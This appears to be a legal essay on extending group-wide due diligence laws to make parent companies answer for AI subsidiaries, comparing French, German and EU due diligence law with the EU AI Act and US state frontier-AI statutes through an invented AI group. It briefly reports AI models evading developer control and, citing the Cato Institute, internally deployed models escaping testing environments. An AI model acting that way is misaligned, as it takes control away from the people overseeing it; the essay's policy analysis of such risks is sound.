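# Group-wide due diligence laws as a model for making parent companies answer for their AI subsidiaries

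## Parent companies, subsidiaries and the three due diligence laws

Group-wide due diligence laws require a large company to look for and prevent serious harm to people and the environment in its own operations, its subsidiaries and its suppliers. France passed such a law in 2017 and Germany in 2021, and the European Union adopted a directive with the same aim in 2024. The debates behind them were mostly about garment factories, mines and oil wells. The same approach could apply to groups that develop artificial intelligence (AI), where one company may do the research, another may train the models in a different country, and a parent owns both. Such a law would add substantially to the parent's obligations for its subsidiaries, which are ordinarily very limited.

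### Why a parent does not ordinarily pay

A company has separate legal personality, which means that the company, rather than its shareholders, owns its property, signs its contracts and owes its debts. This remains true even when a parent owns every share, as the Supreme Court of India (2012) held in a tax dispute over the transfer of a Cayman Islands company.

Under the companion rule of limited liability, a shareholder can lose what it paid for its shares but does not have to pay the company's debts. This is easy to justify for a small investor who has no say in the business, but the rule also protects a parent company, which can choose its subsidiary's directors, set its budget and collect its profits. Suppose a parent puts €10m into a subsidiary whose operations then do €200m of damage. The victims can sue the subsidiary and take whatever assets and insurance it has. The parent loses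 its €10m, and the victims bear most of the rest. *Extraterritorial liability of parent company for the torts of its subsidiary* (Wilde, 2021) calls it axiomatic that a court cannot automatically hold a parent responsible for its subsidiary's torts (civil wrongs, such as negligence, for which a victim can claim compensation).

Defenders of the rule usually argue that it lets a group attempt a risky venture without staking everything it owns. That argument is weaker for creditors who never agreed to the risk. A bank that lends to a thinly funded subsidiary can charge more interest or demand a guarantee from the parent, but a farmer downstream of the subsidiary's mine can do neither.

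### Disregarding the subsidiary, and suing the parent for its own fault

Courts have long recognised two exceptions. One is to treat parent and subsidiary as a single legal person, which lawyers call piercing or lifting the corporate veil. English courts do this very rarely, broadly where someone uses a company to evade an existing obligation. In *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990), a case about an asbestos group, the Court of Appeal held that a group may legitimately arrange its affairs so that future claims fall on a subsidiary, and that doing so is not enough to pierce the veil.

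A court is more likely to lift the corporate veil on facts like those in an Indian insolvency case reported by LawStreet, where two wholly owned subsidiaries shared directors with the parent and had no business beyond holding leased land. It is much harder to persuade a court to do so when the subsidiary employs engineers and runs a mine or a laboratory.

Under the other exception, the subsidiary remains a separate legal person, and the claimant argues that the parent itself owed and breached a duty of care, meaning a legal duty to take reasonable care not to injure the claimant. David Chandler won on this basis in 2012. He had worked for a subsidiary of Cape plc for about eighteen months between 1959 and 1962, and in 2007 he learned that he had asbestosis. By then the subsidiary no longer existed and had left no insurance that covered his claim. The Court of Appeal held that Cape had owed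 him a duty directly, citing four circumstances: parent and subsidiary were in relevantly the same business, the parent had superior knowledge of the hazard, it knew or ought to have known that the subsidiary's system of work was unsafe, and it ought to have foreseen that the subsidiary would rely on its expertise.

*Vedanta v Lungowe* extended the argument from a subsidiary's employees to people living near its operations. *Parent Companies can have a Duty of Care* (Cambridge University Press, 2019) recounts that 1,826 Zambians who lived near the Nchanga copper mine alleged that repeated toxic discharges since 2005 had damaged their health and their farming. They sued both the Zambian company that ran the mine and its UK parent, Vedanta, a holding company with 19 employees in a group of 82,000. The High Court judge who first heard the case saw a practical reason for suing Vedanta, which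 was that the Zambian subsidiary might not have the money to pay.

On 10 April 2019 the UK Supreme Court unanimously allowed the claim to proceed in England. Lord Briggs, who gave the judgment, said the issue was whether Vedanta had intervened enough in the management of the mine to owe the villagers a duty itself. Courts decide that question of fact under ordinary principles of negligence, with no special category for parent companies. According to the law firm Ashurst's *Parent Company Liability post-Vedanta*, one piece of evidence against Vedanta was its own sustainability report, in which it described setting environmental standards for the whole group, training staff in them and monitoring compliance. The parties settled in 2021, so no court decided whether Vedanta had owed the duty.

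In *Okpabi v Royal Dutch Shell*, the Supreme Court considered further what counts as intervention. Over 40,000 people from two communities in the Niger Delta sued over oil spills from pipelines that Shell's Nigerian subsidiary ran from day to day. The Court of Appeal, by a majority, dismissed the claims, partly because it held that a parent can never take on a duty merely by issuing group-wide policies. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in 2021. A group policy may itself contain the error, as Wilde explains, and the parent that wrote it may then be liable for the resulting harm.

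The judges also separated control from management. Every parent controls its subsidiaries in some sense. A court has to find out how far the parent took over, or shared, the running of the particular activity that did the harm, and the organisation chart is only a starting point for that. Leigh Day, a law firm that represents claimants in such cases, reads the judgment as listing four routes to a duty:

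- the parent takes over the management of the activity, or shares in it;
- the parent gives defective advice or issues defective policies for the group;
- the parent takes steps to see that its subsidiaries carry out its policies;
- the parent tells the public that it supervises the subsidiary to a certain degree.

The list is not closed, and a claimant may find some other route.

In these two rulings, the Supreme Court decided only that the claimants had an arguable case that an English court could try. *Okpabi* was still in court in 2025, when the High Court ruled on preliminary points of Nigerian law. Wilde welcomed the decision but warned that the claimants remained a long way from compensation, because they would still have to show that the parent company in London actually managed operations in the Delta.

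A claim over the Fundão dam in Brazil has got further. The dam, which belonged to a joint venture between the mining companies BHP and Vale, collapsed in 2015 and killed 19 people. Malay Mail's *UK court blocks BHP appeal over 2015 Brazil dam collapse liability* (2026) reports that the High Court in London found BHP liable in November 2025 and that the Court of Appeal refused it permission to appeal in May 2026. According to Ashurst, the judge relied on three things to establish control: BHP's hold over board appointments, audits whose findings went to BHP, and spreadsheets in which BHP set deadlines for the joint venture on costs, production and risk. But the judge applied Brazilian law, so the case is weak authority on the English duty of care. The trial on damages is due to begin in April 2027.

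For someone drafting a statute, this case law probably has a worse defect than delay, which is that a parent's duty of care arises from its involvement in the subsidiary. Ashurst tells its clients that some parents will choose closer oversight to prevent negligence, while others will limit their day-to-day intervention to reduce their legal risk. The firm gives no figures on how many choose each, but the incentive is clear. A parent that supervises a dangerous subsidiary creates evidence for a claim against itself, whereas one that doesn't may owe nothing. A statute can remove this incentive by requiring the parent to monitor its subsidiary whether or not it has chosen to get involved. Due diligence laws do this, and they took their content from a standard that was originally voluntary.

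### What due diligence means

In ordinary business, due diligence is a one-off search that a buyer makes before a takeover for risks to itself. The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed on 16 June 2011, use the term for a continuous search for risks to other people. In the same year, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, added a matching human rights chapter to its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises and extended the method to the environment, labour, bribery and other subjects. Its general guidance of 2018 sets out the process in six steps.

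1. The company adopts a policy on responsible conduct and builds it into its management, so that named people have the job of carrying it out.
2. It identifies and assesses the harm that it does or might do, in its own operations and through its business relationships.
3. It stops the harm that it causes, and prevents or reduces the harm that it might cause.
4. It tracks whether its measures work.
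5. It communicates what it found and what it did.
6. Where it has caused harm or contributed to it, it provides a remedy or cooperates in one.

The UN text has similar elements, but it defines due diligence as four activities: assessing impacts, acting on the findings, tracking the response and communicating. It treats the policy commitment and remedy as separate duties.

How much a company must do at the third step depends on its connection to the harm. If it causes the harm, it should stop. If it contributes, it should end its contribution and use whatever influence it has over the others involved. If its only link is that a business partner caused the harm while making the company's product, it should still use its influence but need not pay for the remedy. Because no company can address every harm at once, the Principles allow it to start with the most severe. They measure severity by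 how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be undone.

A company meets the due diligence standard if it looks properly for risks and acts sensibly on what it finds, whether or not an accident follows. A law that adopts the standard can therefore be enforced against a company that never looked, before anyone is hurt. This is harder under negligence law, which requires an injured claimant.

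Nobody could enforce the 2011 texts, however. The UN Principles are not a treaty. Governments that follow the OECD Guidelines run offices called National Contact Points, where anyone can bring a complaint. These offices mediate and publish statements, but they cannot order a company to do anything.

### Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka in Bangladesh, collapsed on the workers of several workshops that made clothes for international brands. CCFD-Terre Solidaire's *Devoir de vigilance des entreprises transnationales* gives the toll as 1,136 dead and more than 2,000 injured. The workshops were the brands' suppliers, not their subsidiaries, so there was no corporate veil for a court to lift. A duty of care would have had to extend through a chain of purchase contracts to reach a buyer in Europe.

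The UN Principles, by then almost two years old, did cover the case, since they extend to harm that a company's business partners cause in making its products. Campaigners concluded that a voluntary standard was not enough. CCFD-Terre Solidaire, a French Catholic charity, pressed for legislation with six other organisations and several deputies. A report on the French law, hosted by the French state's public information site Vie publique, describes the collapse as triggering a worldwide reaction.

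The reaction to Rana Plaza took four years to become law in France. According to the parliamentary record at the end of the French Parliament's *LOI no 2017-399 du 27 mars 2017 relative au devoir de vigilance* (2017), the National Assembly adopted a first bill in March 2015 and the Senate rejected it that November. The Senate rejected the bill again on 1 February 2017, and three weeks later the Assembly used its power to pass it without the Senate's agreement. Although Rana Plaza was a disaster among suppliers, the deputies named parent companies in the law's title, and a single duty covers both subsidiaries and suppliers. A drafter concerned mainly with AI subsidiaries would be borrowing the part of the law that covers subsidiaries, which Vedanta and Shell support better than Rana Plaza does.

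### France, Germany and the European Union

France's duty of vigilance law dates from 27 March 2017 and is in force. A large company must draw up, publish and effectively carry out a vigilance plan that covers the companies it controls and the suppliers with which it has an established relationship. The courts enforce the law. Anyone with a legitimate interest can give the company three months' formal notice and then ask a judge to order it to comply, and victims can claim damages for harm that compliance would have prevented. Parliament also wanted a civil fine, but the Constitutional Council struck it out, as the French Foreign Ministry notes, and left the duties in place. In *A (So Far Unlikely) Day in Court*, Bounfour and Chatelain (2025) counted about a dozen proceedings, of which one had led to a decision on the merits and none to a ruling on damages. Both work for Sherpa, which is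 a claimant in several of the cases, and they blame much of the delay on the companies' procedural objections.

The Bundestag passed Germany's Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) in 2021, and it has been in force since 1 January 2023. It turns the UN steps into statutory tasks, including a risk analysis, preventive and remedial measures and a complaints procedure. The Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA), which the economics ministry supervises, enforces the Act and can investigate, issue orders and impose fines. The legislature expressly declined to create a new claim for damages, so victims who want compensation must rely on ordinary tort law and face the same difficulties as the claimants who came after Mr Chandler. Germany must bring the Act into line with the EU directive by July 2028.

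The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD) entered into force on 25 July 2024. Bueno, Bernaz and colleagues (2024), in *The EU Directive on Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence (CSDDD)*, find that its process broadly follows the UN and OECD texts, and they describe it as the first mandatory due diligence instrument to combine a public supervisor with civil liability. Omnibus I, the package of amendments that narrowed the directive in 2026, kept that combination but weakened it. According to the European Commission's current summary, national authorities can issue orders and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide net turnover, while liability to victims depends on each country's own law. The directive reaches companies through national laws, which member states must adopt by 26 July 2028 and apply from 26 July 2029, so it has no enforcement record yet.

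### An invented AI group

A hypothetical but plausible AI group has a parent company with its seat in an EU member state. The group has 1,500 employees, 1,100 of them in that state, and an annual turnover of €2.4bn, including €1.6bn earned in the EU. One subsidiary does research in the United Kingdom. Another, in a Gulf state, trains the group's models in a data centre it rents. An outside contractor, in which the parent holds no shares, tests the models before release.

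Suppose the Gulf subsidiary trains a model carelessly, the contractor's tests miss the fault, and the model then wrecks a hospital's computer systems. The hospital can sue the subsidiary, but the subsidiary rents its most valuable equipment and may own little that a court could seize. An attempt to lift the corporate veil would probably fail, because the subsidiary has staff and does real work.

A claim that the parent owed its own duty of care would depend on who ran the training. If engineers at the parent wrote the safety procedure and approved each stage, the hospital has the start of a case under reasoning like that in *Okpabi*. If the parent left all this to managers in the Gulf and read a quarterly report, the case is much weaker. The hospital may not learn which happened until it has sued and obtained the internal documents. The parent's relationship to the contractor is roughly that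 of a clothing brand to a workshop in the Rana Plaza.

All three laws would have required a parent within their scope to examine the Gulf subsidiary before the accident. This parent might not be in scope, because the laws count a domestic company's employees, and 1,500 people is a small workforce for a group with €2.4bn in turnover.

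## What AI safety laws ask of a corporate group today

The main AI safety laws are the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and the statutes that California, New York and Illinois enacted in 2025 and 2026. Whether they apply depends on the computing power that a developer uses to train a model and, in the United States, also on revenue, but not on the number of employees. The invented group could therefore come under them even if its workforce is too small for the due diligence laws. But they bind the company that trained the model or the company that sells it, and either may be a subsidiary.

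### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, which can perform many kinds of task and underlie products such as chatbots. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, Article 3(3) defines a provider as a person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that this includes companies established outside the EU that bring a model onto the EU market.

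A provider's duties depend on how much computation went into training the model, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025) gives the lower threshold as more than 10^23 operations for a model that can generate language or turn text into images or video. Stricter rules apply above 10^25 operations, because the Act presumes that such a model poses a systemic risk (DLA Piper, 2025). The provider must then reduce that risk over the model's whole life. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has, or foreseeably might have, "high impact capabilities", according to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*.

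The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the most useful explanation of "provider" for a corporate group. They do not bind a court, but the Commission intends to follow them in enforcement. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* summarises an example that fits a parent and its subsidiary. If company B develops a model for company A, and A places it on the market, A is the provider. A parent that sells its subsidiary's model under its own brand therefore has a provider's obligations, even if none of its own staff trained the model.

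The definition does not cover the same parent if the subsidiary sells the model to EU customers under the subsidiary's own brand, because the subsidiary then both develops and markets the model, and the definition does not depend on ownership. A group can therefore choose, to some extent, which of its companies answers to the Commission by choosing whose name goes on the product.

That choice may also affect the size of the fine. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to impose fines under Article 101 of up to €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For the invented group, 3% of turnover is €72m. But the article refers to the provider's turnover, so if the provider is a subsidiary with few sales of its own, the ceiling might be only €15m. EU competition authorities usually count the whole group's turnover, and the Commission may well do the same here. The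 power is too new for a court to have ruled on this, so anyone drafting a parent duty should specify in the text whose turnover counts.

### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share most of their wording, which comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. It defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500m in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it. The statute does not define control, and Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* warns that affiliates could include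 major investors.

The first version of New York's law covered developers that spent more than $5m on computing for a single model and more than $100m in total, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's revenue test instead. Illinois adopted the same test in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026.

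The revenue test counts the whole group's revenue but adds no duty for the parent. Suppose the Gulf subsidiary earns €20m a year from a few contracts, far below the $500m threshold. Because the group has a turnover of €2.4bn, the subsidiary is still a large frontier developer and must meet the stricter requirements, while the parent has no obligations.

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft, uses outside assessors and governs itself. It must also publish a report when it releases a new model and send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. The developer largely decides what the framework contains. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a paper by the advocacy group Americans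 for Responsible Innovation, objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. That seems right of the state laws, which penalise a developer for breaking its own framework but set no minimum standard for it.

The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It requires a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1bn of property. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. An attack that wrecked one hospital's computer systems might cost €200m and injure ten patients. The framework need not address a risk of that size, although the developer would have to report the incident if its loss of control over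 the model caused an injury.

The three laws differ mainly in their timing, territorial reach and supervision.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Territorial limit | None in the text | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | None in general; the ownership filing concerns models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in Illinois |
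| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Filing on ownership | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty for breach of the main duties | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation |

A $1m penalty is about 0.04% of the invented group's annual turnover. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The New York and Illinois laws also state that they give private persons no right to sue over a violation.

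The New York and Illinois laws use the words "ultimate parent" only in their rules on the ownership filing. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the filing must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more in the developer. This shows the state who owns the developer but doesn't require the owner to do anything about safety. The Illinois audit reaches a little further into the group, because the auditor must assess whether the developer has given senior staff real power to carry out the framework. A good auditor might discover that the parent makes the decisions, but the Act does not make clear whether the auditor can demand papers that only the parent holds.

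To hold the parent responsible, an attorney general could argue that a parent which orders and pays for a training run has "initiated" it. In New York and Illinois, where the definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert", the attorney general could also argue that this might describe a parent and subsidiary that plan a training run together. Both arguments are plausible, but they depend on the parent's involvement in the particular run. A parent that sets a budget once a year and leaves the rest to local managers has a good defense against both, as it would in a negligence claim.

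Groups could also exploit a gap in how the laws count computing power. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Suppose the Gulf subsidiary trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and the UK subsidiary then refines it with another 2 × 10^25. The finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations and counts as a frontier model, but if the laws are read literally, neither company is a frontier developer because neither passed the threshold alone. The laws add affiliates together for revenue but not for computing power. A court might reject this reading, since SB 53 directs courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purpose, and New York's "acting in concert" wording would also count against it. An amendment to Illinois's SB 315 distinguished "unaffiliated" persons who modify a model from its original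 developer, but that wording is missing from the final Act.

None of these laws deals with a parent that overrides its subsidiary's safety procedures. Suppose the subsidiary's framework promises an outside test before each release, and the parent tells it to skip the test to meet a launch date. The subsidiary can be fined for breaking its own framework, but the parent has not broken any of these laws unless it is itself a developer. New York's Act expressly leaves a developer free to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, so the subsidiary could blame its parent, but this would not impose a duty on the parent.

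### Three cases in the invented group

We assume from here on that the Gulf subsidiary does all the training itself and uses more than 10^26 operations, so the splitting problem does not arise.

If the parent sells the model in the EU under its own name, the AI Act binds the parent as provider. The parent cannot meet a provider's obligations without finding out how the subsidiary trained the model, so here the Act comes close to imposing a duty to supervise. Under the US laws, the subsidiary is the developer. New York's Act applies only if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in that state, and California's attorney general might struggle to sue a Gulf company that does no business in California.

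In this case, the Commission can fine the parent, but the AI Act gives the hospital no claim for compensation. It is also somewhat unclear how the Act applies to accidents during training. The Commission considers that a model's life begins with its first large training run, according to the compliance firm Dastra. But a company becomes a provider only when it places a model on the market, and Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) finds that the guidelines offer no significant explanation of what a provider owes before then. If the model attacks the hospital while still in training, the parent can argue that it was not yet a provider.

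If the group instead keeps the model for its own use, that use counts as placing the model on the EU market when the internal process is essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or when it affects the rights of people in the EU (Bird & Bird, *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*). A model that runs the billing system for the group's European customers probably qualifies. It is then less obvious which company is the provider, since nobody has sold the model under any name. If the UK subsidiary uses the model only to write and test code for the next model, the AI Act probably binds no one. The Act would apply to the model later if the group built it into a product and sold that product in the EU, because recital 97 then treats the model as placed on the market too.

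The US laws are better designed for internal use, since the framework must cover it. They bind the Gulf subsidiary, if they reach it at all. But they deal with a developer's internal use of its own models, and here the user is a sister company. None of the three statutes settles whether the sister counts as a third party. If it does, the subsidiary has "deployed" the model and must publish a report, unless the sister is mainly developing or evaluating that model. If it doesn't, the subsidiary reports confidentially to the state. The harm left uncovered is damage to an outsider from a model the group never released. The Cato Institute observes that this concern is no longer theoretical, citing recent incidents in which internally deployed models escaped their testing environments.

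Suppose the subsidiary licenses the model to a customer in Brazil, whose software damages a hospital there. The subsidiary has placed nothing on the EU market. New York's Act does not apply if the model was neither developed nor used there. On a literal reading, SB 53 and SB 315 do apply to the subsidiary, because they define a developer by what it has trained and their main duties have no territorial limit. But a state attorney general would have few practical ways to enforce them in the Gulf. The Brazilian customer is not a frontier developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that companies that merely license or build on others' models fall outside New York's definition.

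These laws leave practically all harm in this case uncovered, even a catastrophe, as long as it happens in Brazil. The AI Act becomes relevant only if the customer builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU. The guidelines then generally treat the original developer as the provider, or the customer if the developer had clearly excluded the EU market. The parent has no duty under any of the four laws, even though it has its seat in the EU and fully controls the company that trained the model. A due diligence law would apply to the parent because of its seat and extend to the companies it controls, so the customer's location would matter much less.

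### Where the AI Act and the CSDDD overlap

A large EU parent company may eventually be subject to both the AI Act and the CSDDD. *The EU AI Act and the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive*, by the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), focuses mainly on which law prevails when both require a company to assess the same risk. Article 1(3) of the directive gives priority to another EU law that pursues the same objectives and contains more extensive or more specific obligations. BIICL expects companies to argue that doing the risk management required by the AI Act also fulfils their due diligence obligations.

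BIICL gives the example of an AI system that an employer uses to hire or manage workers. The AI Act classes such systems as high-risk, so the provider must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If the system still harms workers, BIICL asks whether complying with the AI Act is enough, or whether the company should also have carried out the broader human rights assessment under the directive. The directive requires companies to consult the people they may affect, including workers, and the AI Act does not. BIICL thinks the directive arguably prevails on this point, because the AI Act expressly leaves existing employment and fundamental rights law intact.

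The Commission's 2025 proposal for Omnibus I limited due diligence to direct business partners unless a company had plausible information about harm further along the chain. BIICL asks whether a company may wait for such information about a high-risk AI system, or should assume from the classification that there may be harm beyond its direct partners. It also notes that the Digital Services Act separately requires very large online platforms to assess risks to fundamental rights, and it calls on the Commission to clarify how the laws interact.

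BIICL was writing about high-risk systems and a proposal that has since changed, so its conclusions do not automatically apply to the training of general-purpose models. The companies' argument also looks weaker for a group like the invented one. Article 1(3) applies only to the extent that two provisions conflict, and the AI Act cannot easily conflict with the directive on matters it does not regulate. When the Gulf subsidiary licenses a model to Brazil, the AI Act imposes no duty that could displace the parent's due diligence. The argument is much stronger when the parent is itself the provider and has already assessed the same model for the same risk. A drafter could avoid most of the dispute by allowing the parent to reuse an AI Act assessment as evidence, while stating that the assessment does not discharge the duty to supervise the subsidiary.

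### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Several of these gaps arise because a law applies only once a particular model has crossed a threshold or entered a market. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the company instead. Their law would apply to any business that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing. It would regulate what the business does as a whole, including matters that do not concern any one model, such as how it guards secret algorithms or watches for sabotage by its own staff. They compare this with financial services and insurance, where US regulators supervise firms because risky products change too quickly to regulate one at a time.

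Much of their case is against computing thresholds. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, used a threshold of 10^26 operations, and the governor vetoed it in September 2024. They point to the o1 model that OpenAI released that month, which owed much of its improvement to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and to extra computation while answering a question. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so a training threshold set at that level would have missed it.

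Ball and Ramakrishnan also show how hard it is to define a computation threshold. Developers use existing models to generate training data, and a legislator has to decide whether to count the computation used to produce that data. If a training run fails halfway and restarts from a saved copy, the legislator also has to decide whether to count the repeated part twice. A large model may design a more efficient successor that falls below the threshold. States could settle these questions differently, and companies could design their training to stay just under the threshold. SB 53 counts refinement after the original training run, which resolves one difficulty, but its definition does not address generated data or failed runs.

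The US state laws are a compromise between the two approaches. They use a model's computing power to determine whether a company is a frontier developer, but most of the duties they then impose concern the company's procedures. A spending test would remove the need to measure computing power. If the law counted the whole group's spending, the test would also cover the invented group in all three cases above, even while the group was still preparing a model.

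The most obvious objection is that dangerous models may come from companies that spend little. Caputo (2025) writes that regulators could concentrate on large companies because models improved mainly through ever larger training runs, which required resources that regulators could track. He sees increasing evidence that this period is ending. If smaller developers can reach similar capabilities by other means, a law aimed at big spenders will miss them. In SB 53, California's legislators found that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. But this objection applies at least as strongly to a computing threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not claim that their approach should be the only one, and it seems reasonable to begin with the five to ten US companies that they believe are at the frontier.

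A regulator that supervises only a handful of powerful companies may also end up serving them. Lawfare discusses this risk in connection with a 2026 proposal for a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that would make binding rules for all frontier developers under government supervision. Critics fear that the industry would capture this body, or that the body's rules would stifle the industry. Lawfare's answer is to design the body's governance and its relationship with the supervising agency carefully. The danger of capture is real, but it comes from having few companies to regulate, and a law that used a computing threshold would currently cover much the same companies.

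For corporate groups, a more basic difficulty is deciding what the "entity" is. The invented group could put its research budget in the UK subsidiary, its training costs in the Gulf and its data-centre contracts in a new company, so that none of them spent enough to qualify. Adding up the spending of all affiliates, as the state laws already do with revenue, would prevent this but would not settle which company has to carry out the duty. If the duty falls on the company that trains the models, a parent can continue to give the orders without answering for them. The law therefore has to place the duty on the parent, which requires a test of control and a rule for groups with several layers of ownership.

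## Choosing which parents are bound and which subsidiaries they answer for

Before writing a duty for parent companies, drafters have to choose a size threshold and a test of control. The threshold sets how large a company or group must be before the law applies, and the test of control decides which companies count as the parent's subsidiaries. France, Germany and the EU chose differently on both, so an AI group may have extensive obligations under one law and none under another.

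### How large a company must be

France's 2017 vigilance law applies to companies based on their number of employees, regardless of turnover. A company must have a vigilance plan if, at the end of two consecutive financial years, it employs at least 5,000 people together with its French subsidiaries, or at least 10,000 together with all its subsidiaries worldwide.

The French law is less clear about which legal forms of company it covers. Parliament placed the duty in the chapter of the commercial code on the *société anonyme*, the usual form for a listed company. The trade union confederation CGT reads the law as also covering the simplified joint-stock company (SAS), which many start-ups choose. A legal commentary, Ritimo's *Analyse juridique de la loi*, takes the opposite view. The dispute matters for AI because Mistral, the best-known French developer, is an SAS. German legislators avoided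 it by applying the Bundestag's *Act on Corporate Due Diligence Obligations in Supply Chains* (2021), the LkSG, to enterprises "regardless of their legal form".

The LkSG also relies on headcount, but only within Germany. The threshold was 3,000 employees when the law took effect in 2023, and has been 1,000 since 1 January 2024. The law covers enterprises above this threshold that have their seat, headquarters or principal place of business in Germany. It also covers foreign enterprises that meet the threshold and have a German branch (an office that is not a separate company). According to the German government's *FAQ on the Supply Chain Act* (CSR in Deutschland, 2025), the headcount includes employees posted abroad and agency workers who stay longer than six months, but not freelancers.

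The CSDDD applies to companies formed in the EU based on both headcount and turnover. Before the Omnibus I amendments, *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Union, 2025) covered those with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450m in worldwide turnover. The current version (European Union, 2026) raises these thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5bn.

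For companies formed outside the EU, only turnover earned in the EU matters. The turnover threshold for them also rose from €450m to €1.5bn. The directive applies to a company only if it meets the conditions in two consecutive financial years, and stops applying after two years in which it does not.

A separate test covers businesses that earn royalties from franchises or similar licences in the EU. Royalties must now exceed €75m and turnover must exceed €275m, up from €22.5m and €80m before the amendment. The licences must ensure a common identity, a common business concept and uniform business methods, as hotel and fast-food franchises typically do. An ordinary licence to use an AI model would rarely qualify, because the customer keeps its own brand and decides how to run its business.

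### Adding up the companies in a group

The CSDDD has a second test to stop groups from avoiding the directive by spreading their staff and sales among several companies. This test applies to the ultimate parent, defined as a company that controls at least one other and is controlled by none. The directive covers this parent if the group reaches the thresholds in its consolidated accounts, which present the group as one business and leave out sales between its members. The presidency of the Council of the EU (2024) described this calculation as a measure against circumvention.

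Suppose a holding company with 40 employees owns three subsidiaries, each with 2,000 employees and €600m in sales to outside customers. None of the four companies meets the EU test alone. Together they have 6,040 employees and a turnover of €1.8bn, so the holding company has to carry out due diligence for the whole group.

Germany adds up employees in a similar way but starts from the highest company in the group's German part, even if a foreign company controls it. That company counts as the parent, and its total includes everyone its affiliated companies employ in Germany. Counting runs only upwards, as CSR in Deutschland explains, so a subsidiary does not count the staff of its parent or sister companies.

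This leaves a gap for foreign groups. Suppose a US developer directly owns two German companies with 700 employees each. Neither reaches the 1,000-employee threshold, and there is no German parent to which the law could credit all 1,400. On a literal reading, the law doesn't credit them to the US developer either, because the Bundestag tied the rule on adding up a group's employees to the test for enterprises based in Germany, not to the test for foreign enterprises with German branches. No company in the group would then have a due diligence duty. If the developer put both companies under a German holding company, the holding company would have one.

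### The invented group under each law

The table shows how each test applies to the invented AI group, which has 1,500 employees (1,100 of them in the parent's home country) and turnover of €2.4bn, assuming these figures hold for two years.

| Law and home of the parent | Threshold | Does the law apply? |
|---|---|---|
| French law, parent in France | 5,000 employees in the French part of the group, or 10,000 in the whole group | No |
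| LkSG, parent in Germany | 1,000 employees in Germany | Yes, with 1,100 |
| CSDDD before amendment, parent in the EU | More than 1,000 employees and €450m worldwide | Yes |
| CSDDD now, parent in the EU | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5bn worldwide | No, because it has only 1,500 employees |
| CSDDD before amendment, parent outside the EU | More than €450m earned in the EU | Yes |
| CSDDD now, parent outside the EU | More than €1.5bn earned in the EU | Yes, with €1.6bn |

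If the parent transferred 101 of its employees in Germany to its UK subsidiary, it would have 999 left in Germany and the LkSG would no longer apply, even though the group would be training the same models with the same number of people.

The result in the last four rows is stranger. Before the amendment, the directive covered the group wherever its parent had its seat. Now it covers the group if the parent is American but not if it is French or German. EU legislators presumably dropped the headcount test for foreign companies because employees in California, unlike sales in the EU, don't connect a company to the EU market. That is reasonable, but once the employee threshold for EU companies rose to 5,000, a European group with high sales and too few employees could escape a duty that an otherwise identical American group would owe.

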